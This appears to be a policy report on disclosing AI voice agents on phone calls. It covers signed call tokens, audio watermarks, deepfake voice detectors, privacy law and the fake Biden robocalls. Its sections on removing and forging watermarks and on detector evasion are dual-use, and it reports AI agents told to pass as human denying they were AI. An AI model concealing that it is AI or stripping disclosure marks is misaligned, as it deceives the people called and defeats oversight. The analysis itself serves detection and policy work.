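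When a patient phones the clinic and its AI voice agent answers, the token in the set-up message describes the patient, so the clinic needs a way to sign its reply. The IETF developed a standard for this, Connected Identity, partly because sophisticated attackers can redirect calls to the wrong destination. VESPER uses it to let the answering party return a signed token in the message that accepts the call.

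Hardman puts the token in a different part of the reply because he thinks existing SIP equipment neither expects nor preserves an Identity header in a reply. His version can also send the token earlier, while the phone is still ringing, so the patient could see it before anyone speaks. The clinic's dossier may include proof that it has authorised an AI to take its calls. This comes closer than the other designs to a signed disclosure, but it proves only that an AI is allowed to answer, and the patient might still reach the receptionist.

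## Can a watermark in the voice survive a phone call, and can it be removed or faked?

Unlike a signed statement in the call's set-up messages, a watermark in the voice can cross non-IP networks and starts only when the synthetic voice does. In laboratory tests, some watermarks survive the narrow bandwidth and conventional codecs of phone calls. Most fail when software rebuilds the speech from scratch, and a watermark detector can't identify a synthetic voice if the generator never added a mark.

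### How a learned watermark works

Older audio watermarks follow hand-written rules, such as adding a faint echo, while most recent ones come from machine learning. Engineers train two neural networks together: a generator, which produces a faint signal to add to the speech, and a detector, which looks for that signal. During training, software distorts the marked speech before it reaches the detector, for example by adding noise or compressing it. The software then adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's errors and the audible change to the speech. After many rounds, the generator tends to put the signal where it survives those distortions and listeners are unlikely to notice it.

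In the simplest designs, the marked speech is *x* + *αδ*, where *x* is the original speech, *δ* is the generator's signal and *α* sets its strength. A larger *α* makes the mark easier to detect but also easier to hear.

Much of the later work is modeled on AudioSeal, a watermarking system from researchers at Meta. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) describes how its detector estimates the probability that each audio sample is watermarked, so it can show which part of a recording carries the mark. That would suit a call in which a human hands over to an AI voice agent partway through. AudioSeal can also carry a short message that identifies the model behind the voice, but a "zero-bit" watermark, which is either present or absent, could be enough for a disclosure rule.

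*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes a trade-off between how much data a watermark can carry, how well it survives and how audible it is. It cites a test in which common changes to the sound raised the share of misread bits in Audiowmark, a popular hand-designed watermark, from about 3% to 14%. Developers of learned watermarks can include such changes in training, but these watermarks have no common standard, and one system's detector generally can't read another's marks.

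### What a phone call does to the mark

Phone audio with 8,000 samples a second cannot represent sound above 4,000 Hz, and traditional lines also remove most sound below about 300 Hz. A watermark made for music or podcasts may lie largely outside this range. For example, the watermark in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) normally uses the band from 2,153 to 7,321 Hz, which held only 4.5% of the energy in a phone recording. A band from 345 to 3,618 Hz held 94.4%.

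When the researchers moved the watermark to the lower band, the detector verified it in all 72 telephone clips under all eight kinds of processing they tried. The move lowered the score on PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate speech, by 0.25 points on a scale that tops out at about 4.6. The result is encouraging, but with only 72 clips tested, the true failure rate could still be about 4%.

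Conventional codecs discard detail that listeners won't miss, which can include an inaudible watermark. Internet calls can also lose packets, which usually hold about 20 milliseconds of speech each, and the receiving phone fills each gap with a guess that contains no watermark. A watermark that repeats throughout the speech can tolerate gaps. The detector in *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) still found the watermark almost every time, even with 95% of a clip removed.

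Noise suppression can remove a faint watermark along with the background noise. Chernin and Fetaya added noise as loud as the speech and then cleaned the audio with two neural denoisers. They measured detection of each watermark by F1, which combines missed marks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. AudioSeal scored about 0.03, the best older system about 0.6, and their own system, CRAW, about 0.95. Few calls are that noisy, but AudioSeal did little better when the speech was clearly louder than the noise.

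A live call also limits how long marking can take. Rabhi and colleagues say that delays above 200 milliseconds disturb a conversation, and that AudioSeal and three similar systems need at least a second of audio at a time. CRAW needs the whole clip before it can start, then takes 171 milliseconds on a graphics processor, mostly for a step that improves the sound. There is often more time to mark an AI voice agent's speech than a human's, because software can generate a phrase faster than it plays it.

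### CallShield: a mark that proves who is calling

CallShield, which lets a customer recognise her bank, works on ordinary 8 kHz phone audio. Its generator processes 320 samples (40 milliseconds) at a time and uses only sound the speaker has already produced. On a computer roughly as powerful as a phone, it took about 12 milliseconds to hide each bit and 4 milliseconds to read it.

Individual bits are not very reliable. At the default strength, the detector read 92% of bits correctly on clean speech and recovered 67% of 16-bit messages intact. If the errors were independent, it would have recovered only about 26% (0.92¹⁶), so the errors must cluster in certain stretches of speech. Rabhi and colleagues found many failures in silence and in long, low vowels, where there is little sound to mask the watermark.

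CallShield therefore adds error correction and retries to an exchange of four messages:

1. The caller's phone announces that it wants to identify itself.
2. The called person's phone replies with a random challenge, hidden in her own speech.
3. The caller's phone returns a code computed from the challenge and a secret key that the two phones share.
4. The called person's phone checks the code and confirms.

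The challenge and the reply each contain 128 bits, which error correction expands to 511. At 25 bits a second, each takes more than 20 seconds to send.

| Test | Success on first try | Success within three tries, with a stronger mark each time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 86% | 99.2% |
| Low-pass filter on a fifth of the audio | 70% | 98% |
| Band-pass filter on a fifth of the audio | 62% | 95% |

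A successful first try took 55 seconds. Calls that needed all three tries took 63 seconds on average, and the slowest took 106. That is a long time to talk to a possible fraudster before finding out who is calling. But CallShield never accepted a caller without the key, and a recording of an earlier call is useless to an attacker because each call gets a new challenge.

These results come from simulations. Rabhi and colleagues used speech from about 260 hours of US phone conversations among 543 people, then added noise, echo, filtering and delays of up to 120 milliseconds. They say the tests cover compression, but the only kind they list reduces differences in loudness. They list no phone codec or lost packets, so the 99.2% figure is weak evidence of how often CallShield would work on a real call.

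CallShield verifies a key and doesn't identify the type of voice, but it could also carry an "AI" message. A message as short as its opening announcement would need 46 bits, including those that mark its start, and take less than two seconds to send. An AI voice agent could repeat it throughout the call. Under moderate distortion, the opening announcement got through more than 90% of the time. But anyone could copy a fixed message because it contains no secret, and Rabhi and colleagues did not test this use.

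### Ultrasound Watermark: a mark that proves a person is speaking

*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) marks human speech instead. The caller's phone plays six tones at 20,000 Hz and above, too high for most people to hear, and records their reflections from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. A generator combines the reflections with the speech to produce a watermark in the audible sound. The ultrasound isn't sent over the call. A detector on the other phone checks whether the watermark fits live speech, so both people need the app.

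The researchers recorded 22 people reading the same ten sentences, typical of phone scams, on eight phones in homes, offices, a laboratory and outdoors. On clean audio, the detector found 93% of marked samples with a false positive rate of 1%. Recent high-end phones took 15 to 24 milliseconds to mark each 200 milliseconds of speech, while some older phones took about 160. In a separate eight-day trial with five people, the system also worked over live internet calls.

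Resampling, MP3 compression and mild noise barely affected detection. Echo reduced it to 80%, and AAC, a codec common in music and video streaming, reduced it to 1%.

The filter tests are more worrying for telephone use. Detection was 92% after the researchers removed high frequencies, but it fell to 2% when they removed everything below 500 Hz and to 29% when they kept only 300 to 8,000 Hz. The watermark seems to depend on low frequencies that traditional phone lines also remove.

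Hao and colleagues tested codecs used in internet calls with a more lenient detector setting, which wrongly identified 19% of unmarked samples as watermarked even before compression. The 98% in the first row therefore isn't an improvement on the 93% above. The two codec names marked "probably" are inferred from the bit rates.

| Codec | Samples per second | Bit rate (kbit/s) | Marked samples detected | Unmarked samples wrongly accepted |
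|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98% | 19% |
| G.711 | 8,000 | 64 | 98% | 19% |
| Opus | 16,000 | 96 | 97% | 20% |
| Probably G.722 | 16,000 | 64 | 45% | 6% |
| Opus | 16,000 | 48 | 8% | 50% |
| Probably Opus | 16,000 | 16 | 7% | 45% |
| Speex | 16,000 | 16 | 6% | 1% |

The test in the second row doesn't appear to include the filters on a real phone line, which remove low frequencies. G.711, the standard codec of traditional digital phone networks, doesn't remove them itself, so the promising result may not hold on a real call. With Opus at 48 kbit/s, the detector accepted half of the unmarked samples and only 8% of the marked ones, which is worse than guessing. Internet calls often use Opus at lower rates.

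This system marks human calls rather than AI calls, which is the reverse of what a disclosure rule needs. A missing mark could mean that the caller is an AI voice agent, a human without the app, or a human whose call went through the wrong codec. A person with a speech disability who talks through a synthesiser would fail the check on every call. The clinic's agent would fail it too, even if it had told the patient that it was AI.

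### When software rebuilds the speech

A neural codec uses one network to reduce speech to a short sequence of codes and another to generate new speech from them. The words and the voice sound the same, but the new waveform may not contain the watermark. Ordinary phone lines still use conventional codecs, but internet calling services could adopt neural ones to save bandwidth, and someone could use one to remove a watermark with little loss of quality.

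Chernin and Fetaya tested five earlier watermarks on 2,620 speech clips with three neural codecs. The best F1 score among the five was 0.252, which means the detector found about 15% of the marked clips at the 1% false positive rate they used. CRAW scored between 0.826 and 0.987, which means its detector found roughly 71% to 98% of the marked clips.

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) reports that AudioSeal's detector found 63% of marks with EnCodec at 6 kbit/s, compared with about 8% in Chernin and Fetaya's test with the same codec. Different scoring probably explains much of the gap. Chernin and Fetaya counted how many bits of the hidden message the detector read correctly, while Juvela used AudioSeal's separate signal that a mark is present. A disclosure rule needs only that signal, so the CRAW comparison probably makes AudioSeal look worse for this purpose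 than it is.

Both studies made watermarks more likely to survive by including neural codecs in training, but the results depended on which codecs they used. When Juvela trained a watermark with EnCodec alone, the detector found 99.7% of marks after EnCodec compression but only about 2% after SpeechTokenizer compression. Training with two very compact codecs, Mimi and SNAC, gave the broadest protection. The table shows the share of marks found at a 1% false positive rate.

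| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark, trained with Mimi and SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Sound above 4,000 Hz removed | 100% | 100% | 69.4% |
| Opus at 32 kbit/s | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| EnCodec at 6 kbit/s (neural) | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer (neural) | 2.2% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| NanoCodec (neural) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |
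| Three neural codecs in a row | 1.8% | 0.1% | 21.9% |

The second and third rows matter most for today's phone calls, and the older watermarks do better there. An 8 kHz line removes everything above 4,000 Hz, and the new watermark loses almost a third of its marks as a result. A company that chose its watermark by the neural-codec results alone could get one that works less well on an ordinary call. CRAW seems to avoid this problem, as it scored 0.995 after Chernin and Fetaya reduced the audio to 8,000 samples a second and restored it.

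*Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts speech into the kind of internal representation a neural codec uses, adds a 32-bit message there, and then rebuilds the sound. More training on EnCodec at 24,000 samples a second raised the share of bits that survived that codec from 78.8% to 97.1%, which still leaves about one wrong bit per message. When the researchers first reduced the audio to 16,000 samples a second, the detector did little better than guessing.

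### The price in sound quality

In Hu and colleagues' system, the extra training lowered the PESQ speech-quality score from 3.73 to 3.43. The watermark causes only part of the loss compared with untouched speech, since converting and rebuilding the speech without a watermark already lowered the score to 3.79.

In Chernin and Fetaya's first attempt, broader training alone reduced the PESQ speech-quality score from 4.02 to 3.06. They brought it back to 4.01 with two main changes. First, they let the detector give more weight to the most useful moments in a clip, so the generator no longer had to mark every moment equally. Second, they removed the watermark from the 10% of the sound where it harmed quality most. This made the watermark easier to lose in one of the codecs, though error correction partly made up for that. The removal step also causes most of CRAW's delay, so a live agent might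 have to do without it.

Juvela's watermark reduced sound quality the least, with a PESQ score of 4.39 compared with 4.43 for a version trained without codecs. In a listening test with 26 people, ratings of marked and original speech did not clearly differ. The listeners wore headphones and heard speech with much more bandwidth than a phone call. A phone line would probably hide some flaws, but it would also weaken the watermark.

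### Marks made together with the voice

*Hidden in Plain Tokens* (Milis, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add the mark while the model generates the voice. Many speech models produce a sequence of tokens, numbered units of sound that a decoder turns into audio. At each step, a secret rule divides the possible tokens into a favoured group and the rest, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose a favoured one. To check a recording, the detector converts it back into tokens and counts the favoured ones. Unmarked speech should contain about as many as expected by chance.

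The difficulty is that the conversion often gives different tokens from those the model chose. Let *N* be the number of tokens, *γ* the share that would be favoured by chance, *g* the share that the model actually chose, *r* the chance that a token comes back unchanged, and *h* the number of earlier tokens that the secret rule depends on. The expected score, in standard deviations above chance, is then:

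*z* = √*N* × (*g* − *γ*)/√(*γ*(1 − *γ*)) × *r*^(*h*+1)

Suppose *N* is 400, *γ* is 0.5, *g* is 0.7 and *h* is 1. If every token came back unchanged, *z* would be 8. If only half did, *z* would be 2, which unmarked speech reaches by chance about once in 44 recordings.

Milis and colleagues noticed that when the conversion changes a token, the result is usually one of a few similar tokens. They grouped tokens that the codec tends to swap and favoured whole groups, so a swap within a group does not weaken the watermark. If this raised *r* to 0.8, *z* in the example would be about 5, which unmarked speech would reach in fewer than one in a million recordings.

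On Moshi, a model for spoken conversation, the average odds against a chance detection rose from about 10⁸ to 1 to about 10⁴² to 1, and were still about 10³² to 1 after EnCodec. These are averages of the exponents, so they don't show how many individual recordings would go undetected. Cropping weakened the mark most, and Milis and colleagues consider token-based marks inherently vulnerable to cropping and speed changes. That could matter on internet calls, where phones sometimes stretch or skip a little sound to cope with late packets.

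The method adds almost no delay, which suits a live agent. Its effect on quality depended on the model. Predicted listener ratings for Moshi barely changed. The share of words that transcription software got wrong rose from 3.2% to 5.2% with one text-to-speech model, CosyVoice3, but stayed at about 1% with another, Spark-TTS. A clinic whose agent reads out appointment times would want to check for such errors before using the method.

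### Removing and forging marks

A caller could deliberately use the same codecs and denoisers to remove a watermark. WavMark scored zero in Chernin and Fetaya's tests with every neural codec and denoiser. Training a watermark to survive certain kinds of processing helps against those and some similar kinds, but doesn't reliably help against others. When trained on Mimi alone, Juvela's watermark survived SNAC only 2.3% of the time, so a new codec could defeat a watermark that passes every current test. Serra and colleagues recall an old motto of the field, "Keep Honest People Honest", and note that most watermarks have never offered security comparable to cryptography.

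Forgery means getting a detector to accept a mark that shouldn't be there. Hao and colleagues report how often Ultrasound Watermark accepted a false human voice:

| What the attacker had | False voices accepted |
|---|---|
| A recorded or synthetic voice only | 1% |
| The same, with unrelated mouth movements | 0% |
| A synthetic voice, with matching mouth movements | 30% |
| A recorded voice, with matching mouth movements | 37% |
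| A recording that already carried the victim's watermark, with matching mouth movements | 46% |

Attackers who could only submit audio to the detector and see its score succeeded less than 5% of the time. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector succeeded almost every time once they could make large enough changes to the sound. These successful attacks took more than ten times as long as the system's own processing, which makes them hard to use during a live call, though faster computers will weaken that protection.

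Forging an "AI" mark may not require an attack, because AudioSeal is open source and anyone can add its mark to a recording of a human. Few people would want to do that on a live call, but somebody might do it later to discredit a genuine recording. Milis and colleagues suggest that a strong enough statistical result might justify dismissing fabricated evidence in court. Such a result can rule out chance, but not a false mark added deliberately by someone who knows the secret rule, so a court would also need to know who had access to that rule.

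Asymmetric phase coding protects a watermark against forgery by using a secret key and a public key, which work like those of a digital signature. It does not protect the watermark against removal.

### Who would add the mark and who would check it

The speech service is the best place to add the mark, because it generates the voice. EU law already makes the generator's provider responsible for marking, and Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm guide, notes that the output must be detectable as well as marked. Unlike the signed statements in the previous section, the mark is present even if the sales firm would rather hide the AI, provided the firm rents its voice from a service that marks all its speech.

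The detector could be run on the called person's phone, by her phone company or by an investigator. A detector on her phone could warn her during the call and would keep the audio private, but fraudsters could obtain a copy and study it. Ultrasound Watermark shows how much that can help them. A phone company could keep its detector secret, but it would have to analyse its customers' conversations, which consumer groups have strongly opposed.

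An investigator with a recording has the easiest task because the check doesn't have to happen in real time, the detector can stay secret, and the investigator can ask the speech service to look for its own mark. But somebody must first record the call and complain.

Live checking is harder still without a common standard. A phone that had to recognise marks from ten speech services might need ten detectors, and their false alarms would add up. For a token-based mark, each detector would also need the service's codec and secret rule, which the service may not want to put on millions of phones.

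### What vendors use, and voices that nobody marks

Little public evidence shows what companies add to AI voices on phone calls today. Serra and colleagues list watermarks from research teams at Google, Meta, Microsoft, Adobe and Sony, and a commercial product from Digimarc, but a company may publish a method without using it on calls. The connection settings in OpenAI's calling instructions don't include a watermark, although a service could add one automatically.

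Marking is more established for images, but *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) still began from the observation that nobody knew how widely companies used it. No comparable count appears to exist for AI voice agents, and regulators would need one before they could treat a missing mark as suspicious.

Openly available voice models limit watermarking more severely. Juvela points out that the release of these models has made voice cloning accessible to researchers and software engineers. People who run a model on their own computers control its output, so a law requiring speech services to add watermarks has no practical effect on them. Fraudsters have good reason to choose such a model. The sales firm might choose one too, but it would have to run the software itself or find a supplier that ignores the law, and some firms would find it easier to rent a watermarked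 voice.

The formula from the first section shows that marking more AI voices can help more than making the marks more robust. Suppose AI voice agents make 20% of calls and half of them use generators that add a mark. If 95% of the marks survive the call and are detected, AI makes 11.6% of the calls with no detected mark. A perfect watermark would lower that figure only to 11.1%. Raising the share of agents with marked voices to 90%, with 95% of marks still detected, would lower it to 3.5%.

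## Can an undisclosed AI voice be detected without any mark?

Software can often recognise an AI voice that carries no watermark or signed statement, but not reliably enough to prove a violation. In one of the most realistic published tests on phone calls, a detector caught 88% of the synthetic speech that callers fed directly into the line while wrongly flagging 1% of human speech. At those rates, if AI made one call in a hundred, humans would have made more than half of the flagged calls.

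### How a detector works

As King (2026) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, current detectors have two stages. A feature extractor turns the sound into measurements, and a classifier turns those measurements into a score for how likely the speech is to be synthetic. Some extractors use hand-designed formulas, while others use large neural networks that learned the patterns of human speech from recordings. The best systems in recent contests combined several of each.

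The best detectors mainly pick up small flaws in the waveform rather than odd wording or intonation. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that these flaws often lie above 8,000 Hz, well beyond the 4,000 Hz limit of an ordinary phone line. Detectors can also learn patterns in their training data that have nothing to do with whether a voice is fake. In two well-known collections, genuine recordings began and ended with longer silences than fake ones, so a detector could score well by measuring silence.

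Whoever runs the detector has to choose a threshold score for flagging a call. A lower threshold catches more AI voices but also flags more humans. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake occur at equally high rates. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 5% misses 5% of AI voices and wrongly flags 5% of human ones.

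### Tests on telephone speech

The 88% figure comes from *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025). Eighty people in several countries phoned call-centre agents as either honest customers or fraudsters, and the fraudsters used voice generators of their choice. The calls involved ten generators and at least 16 types of phone, and the researchers kept all of them out of the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the best overall detector caught 88.2% of synthetic speech fed directly into the call and 76.3% of that played through a loudspeaker. The higher figure is more relevant here because an AI voice agent sends its audio straight into the call.

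The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it corresponds to only about 11 of the test's 1,143 genuine segments. The same threshold could also produce a different rate with other callers and lines.

*SENTRY* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 5.05% for speech sent through a simulated phone line and 1.25% for speech with more bandwidth. The two tests used different speakers and generators, so the phone line may explain only part of the gap. The phone test also used fakes from a 2019 collection, which are easier to detect than current ones.

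Some detectors have done much better on clean audio. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, describe an October leaderboard on which the company Podonos compared 28 detectors, using 4,524 short English clips whose correct labels it keeps private. The two winning detectors, both from the authors' own company, Neural Defend, each made three errors. Others did far worse at their default thresholds. Reality Defender's wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real speech it accepted, and Hive's missed 30.5% of the fakes. Podonos has also made telephone versions of the clips, but the October release included no results for them. Neural Defend says that in its own test, on a public test set, one of its detectors was at least 99.69% accurate under 12 codec and telephone conditions.

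None of these tests used software that holds a conversation. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 200 video calls between people and AI agents instructed to pass as human, then ran four freely available detectors on the audio. The best detector had an equal error rate of 23% on agents from one supplier and 26% on agents from the other. At its default threshold, it was right 60% and 49% of the time respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Commercial detectors would probably do better, since most of the free ones on the Podonos leaderboard also scored close to chance. But a phone line would make detection harder for all of them.

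### Generators that the detector has not met

A detector trained on one set of voice generators may fail on another. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026), one detector accepted as real 59% of the fakes in a collection it was not trained on, and a second detector accepted 62% of the fakes in another such collection. King considers unseen generators the hardest problem in the field. He cites evidence that some detectors can miss fakes even from a generator they were trained on, after a change as small as a new random seed.

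Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) argue in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* that more training data can't fully fix detectors' failure to generalize. The sound of a call depends on at least eight things: the device, surroundings, codec, platform processing, speaking style, language, accent and generator. Five options for each would give 390,625 combinations, and a sixth codec would add another 78,125. In their analysis of one strong detector on more than 160 sets of fakes, errors rose sharply for generators released in 2024. The detector did worst when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews and social media, which are more like phone calls than audiobooks are.

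This argument probably overstates the problem for commercial callers. If the sales firm rents its voice from a popular service, detector companies can rent the same voice and train their detectors on it. But the fraudster can choose an obscure model or alter one, so published detection rates don't reliably indicate how often a detector would catch him.

Neural codecs could also increase false alarms. Many voice generators use them, and some detectors work by recognising the traces they leave. If internet calling services adopt them too, as King thinks they may, human voices on those calls will carry the same traces.

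### What people can hear

People are worse than good software at detecting AI voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players recognised 71.2% of fake clips overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial voice services. They also mistook 35.9% of real clips for fakes, up from 27.3% in a similar study in 2021. So people have become more suspicious of human voices without getting better at spotting artificial ones. A software detector was right 94.5% of the time in the same game.

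Earlier studies reviewed in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) found accuracy of about 60% to 73%. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.5% for clips of scam calls, which is worse than guessing. That study had only 22 listeners and 16 clips, and its human speakers read scripts with every "um" written in, which may have made them sound artificial.

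Barrington and colleagues found the opposite, with 80.5% of participants saying they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI. But participants could see the agent's face, and two of the three most common clues were visual. The researchers also revealed that the agent was an AI by asking participants how long they had taken to notice. The agents took almost four seconds on average to reply. That delay would also be a clue on the phone, but it would disappear as agents get faster.

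### Asking the caller to do something difficult

The called person, or her phone, can also test the caller. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking a suspicious caller to do something that voice generators are known to do badly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) describes the steps:

1. The caller gives a name, which the system records and plays to the called person.
2. A recorded voice sets a random task, such as knocking three times while introducing yourself.
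3. The system plays a tone and measures how long the caller takes to start.
4. Software checks the delay, the sound quality, whether the caller did the task, and whether the voice matches the first recording.

*PITCH* (2024) applies the idea to companies, whose staff would give suspicious callers an audio challenge. All three designs predate the current generation of AI voice agents and target callers who impersonate someone. A task stops working once voice generators can do it, so someone has to keep inventing new ones. A receptionist might reasonably hang up if a patient's phone told her to knock on her desk, and a person with a speech disability might be unable to do the task.

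The simplest check is to ask whether the caller is an AI. Barrington and colleagues told their agents to avoid admitting they were AI, and the agents mostly complied, so a denial shows little. But if somebody records the call, a false denial is stronger evidence than silence. In Utah, the duty to disclose also usually arises when someone asks this question.

### What carriers and phone makers offer

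Several products announced in 2026 sound like AI voice detectors but check something else. For example, BNN Bloomberg's *Bell rolling out new tool to detect and flag spoofed phone calls* (2026) says Bell Canada's tool uses AI to flag spoofed calls, but does not describe it as testing whether the voice is synthetic.

Google's fake call detection relies on a silent exchange between two phones that use Google's calling app (Сизов, 2026, *Google запускає функцію виявлення фальшивих дзвінків для захисту від ШІ шахрайства*). If a call seems to come from a saved contact but lacks the confirmation signal, the phone queries the contact's real device and displays a warning if that device reports that it is not calling. This could stop a fraudster who clones a relative's voice and spoofs her number, but it would not flag the sales firm's agent, which calls from its own number.

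Pearce (2026) reports in *Ericsson’s AI voice services tackle fraud detection, scams and deepfakes* that Ericsson's deepfake detection service uses voice prints. A voice print describes how a particular person sounds, so it is better suited to detecting impersonation than to detecting a generic AI voice that imitates nobody.

Ribbon Communications, which makes phone network equipment, has announced a service that would detect synthetic audio inside the network. This is closer to what is needed for a disclosure rule, but Telecompaper's *Ribbon brings out network-level Call Trust Deepfake Detection* reports that customer laboratory trials are not expected to begin until early 2027.

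The Podonos leaderboard is currently the closest thing to an outside test of commercial detectors. Hiya, known for call screening, missed 1.2% of the fake clips it accepted for analysis and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real ones as fake. Pindrop, which sells voice security to call centres, missed 3.7% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Podonos scored the answers, but most companies ran their own detectors, and the clips were not phone calls.

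### False alarms in a million calls

If a phone company checks a million calls with a detector that performs as well as Microsoft's did on speech fed directly into the line, the number of human callers it flags depends heavily on how common AI calls are.

| Share of calls made by AI | AI calls flagged | Human calls flagged | Human share of flagged calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 882 | 9,990 | 91.9% |
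| 1% | 8,820 | 9,900 | 52.9% |
| 5% | 44,100 | 9,500 | 17.7% |
| 20% | 176,400 | 8,000 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 441,000 | 5,000 | 1.1% |

If *a* is the share of calls that are AI, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flagged calls that are human is *f*(1 − *a*)/(*f*(1 − *a*) + *ad*). When AI calls are rare, the false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. At an AI share of 1%, a perfect detection rate would lower the human share of flagged calls only from 52.9% to 49.7%, but halving the false positive rate would lower it to 35.9%.

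The same formula shows how much the choice of test matters.

| Published result | Detection rate | False positive rate | Human share of flags if AI makes 1% of calls | If AI makes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend, clean clips | About 100% | 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.4% |
| Microsoft, phone calls | 88.2% | 1% | 52.9% | 4.3% |
| SENTRY, simulated phone line | 94.95% | 5.05% | 84.0% | 17.5% |
| Best free detector, live agents on video calls | 77% | 23% | 96.7% | 54.4% |
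| Human listeners, commercial voices | 61.3% | 35.9% | 98.3% | 70.1% |

As AI calls become common, most flags will correctly identify an AI voice, but many of those calls will be lawful. Suppose AI makes 20% of calls and nine out of ten AI callers disclose it aloud. At Microsoft's rates, the detector would flag 184,400 calls: 8,000 from humans, 158,760 from AI callers that disclosed it, and 17,640 from AI callers that didn't. About 96% of the flags would be right about the voice, but fewer than one in ten would point to a violation.

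### What a flag can support

Berisha and colleagues recommend using detectors to choose which cases to examine more closely, and not as the main basis for high-stakes decisions. A warning on the called person's screen fits this advice, provided it says that the voice may be synthetic and doesn't accuse the caller of fraud. Some human callers would still be flagged by mistake. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human calls and its errors were independent, a receptionist who makes 100 calls a week would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one false warning that week.

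Flags are more useful to an investigator who can group them by caller. At an AI share of 1%, one flag means about a 47% chance that the caller is an AI. Two flags on separate calls from the same business would raise this to about 99% if the detector's errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, because a detector that misjudges someone's voice or headset once may do so again. Still, an investigator could sensibly start with a company that has flags on most of its calls, and the signature on those calls may help identify the company.

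The investigator then needs other evidence, such as a recording and the company's contract with a speech service. Knowing which service made the voice would help, but Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes* that research on tracing has mostly neglected phone-quality speech.

A detector's flag can't justify a fine by itself, because it doesn't show whether the caller disclosed the AI or whether the law required disclosure, and there is a real chance the voice was human.

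### Who may analyse the call

US wiretap law limits who can run a detector. Federal law generally forbids intercepting the contents of a call unless at least one party consents, and California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential call. The person being called can let her own phone check the voice, which would usually satisfy the federal rule. A phone company that checked every call without asking would have a much weaker legal defense.

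The federal statute defines "contents" as information about the substance, purport or meaning of a communication. A detector that measures only traces of synthesis might therefore not collect contents, but one that transcribes the call would. Software that read the transcripts was the most intrusive method in Barrington and colleagues' test, but it beat every audio detector, with an equal error rate of 8% on one supplier's agents and 23% on the other's.

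In its 2024 inquiry, the FCC also asked whether to adopt privacy rules that protect both callers and the people they call, according to National Law Review's *FCC Proposes First-of-Their-Kind TCPA Rules for AI-Generated Robocalls and Robotexts*.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) argues that data protection and telecommunications law in the EU requires a call detector to use only the information it strictly needs, which excludes what people say and who they are. The paper tests a commercial detector on 10,240 samples and concludes that the detector meets this standard. This supports the claim that the detector doesn't base its decisions on the words spoken, but it still has to receive the audio, and whoever gives it access needs a legal right to do so.

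Running the detector privately on the called person's phone may not reduce accuracy much. In Delgado and colleagues' test, a small model with about 1% as many parameters as the best overall system caught 89.4% of speech fed directly into the call, though it did less well on speech played through a loudspeaker.

### People who speak through synthetic voices

Some people depend on synthetic voices. King describes voices built from recordings of people with motor neurone disease, who may lose the ability to speak. If one of them uses her synthetic voice to phone her pharmacy, a detector that flags the call is correct. At Microsoft's detection rate, it would flag about 88 of every 100 calls she made this way, compared with one in 100 for most other people.

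The FCC's proposed disability exemption would protect a disabled caller who uses an AI voice from a penalty, but a pharmacist who sees a warning about the voice could still hang up. A register of exempt phone numbers could suppress the warning, but callers would have to reveal their disability to join it, and fraudsters would have a reason to spoof the numbers on it. Call-centre workers who use software to change their accents could face the same warnings.

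## What does robocall enforcement show about rules on callers?

Robocall enforcement shows that investigators can find out who made an illegal call but often can't make that person pay. They identified the organiser of the best-known US calls in an AI voice within 17 days, but almost two years later he was still refusing to pay anything. An AI disclosure rule would depend on the same phone companies, investigators and courts.

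### The fake Biden calls

The recording that imitated President Biden in January 2024 cost $150. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and a New Orleans magician turned it into speech with ElevenLabs' voice-generation software. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting to send the message. He told the company to display a phone number belonging to a former chair of the New Hampshire Democratic Party, who had no part in the scheme. On the evening of January 21, two days before the state's primary, Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls urging Democrats to save their votes for November.

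Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership, passed the calls to originating providers. One of these providers, Lingo Telecom, put 3,978 of them on the network and gave each one an A attestation.

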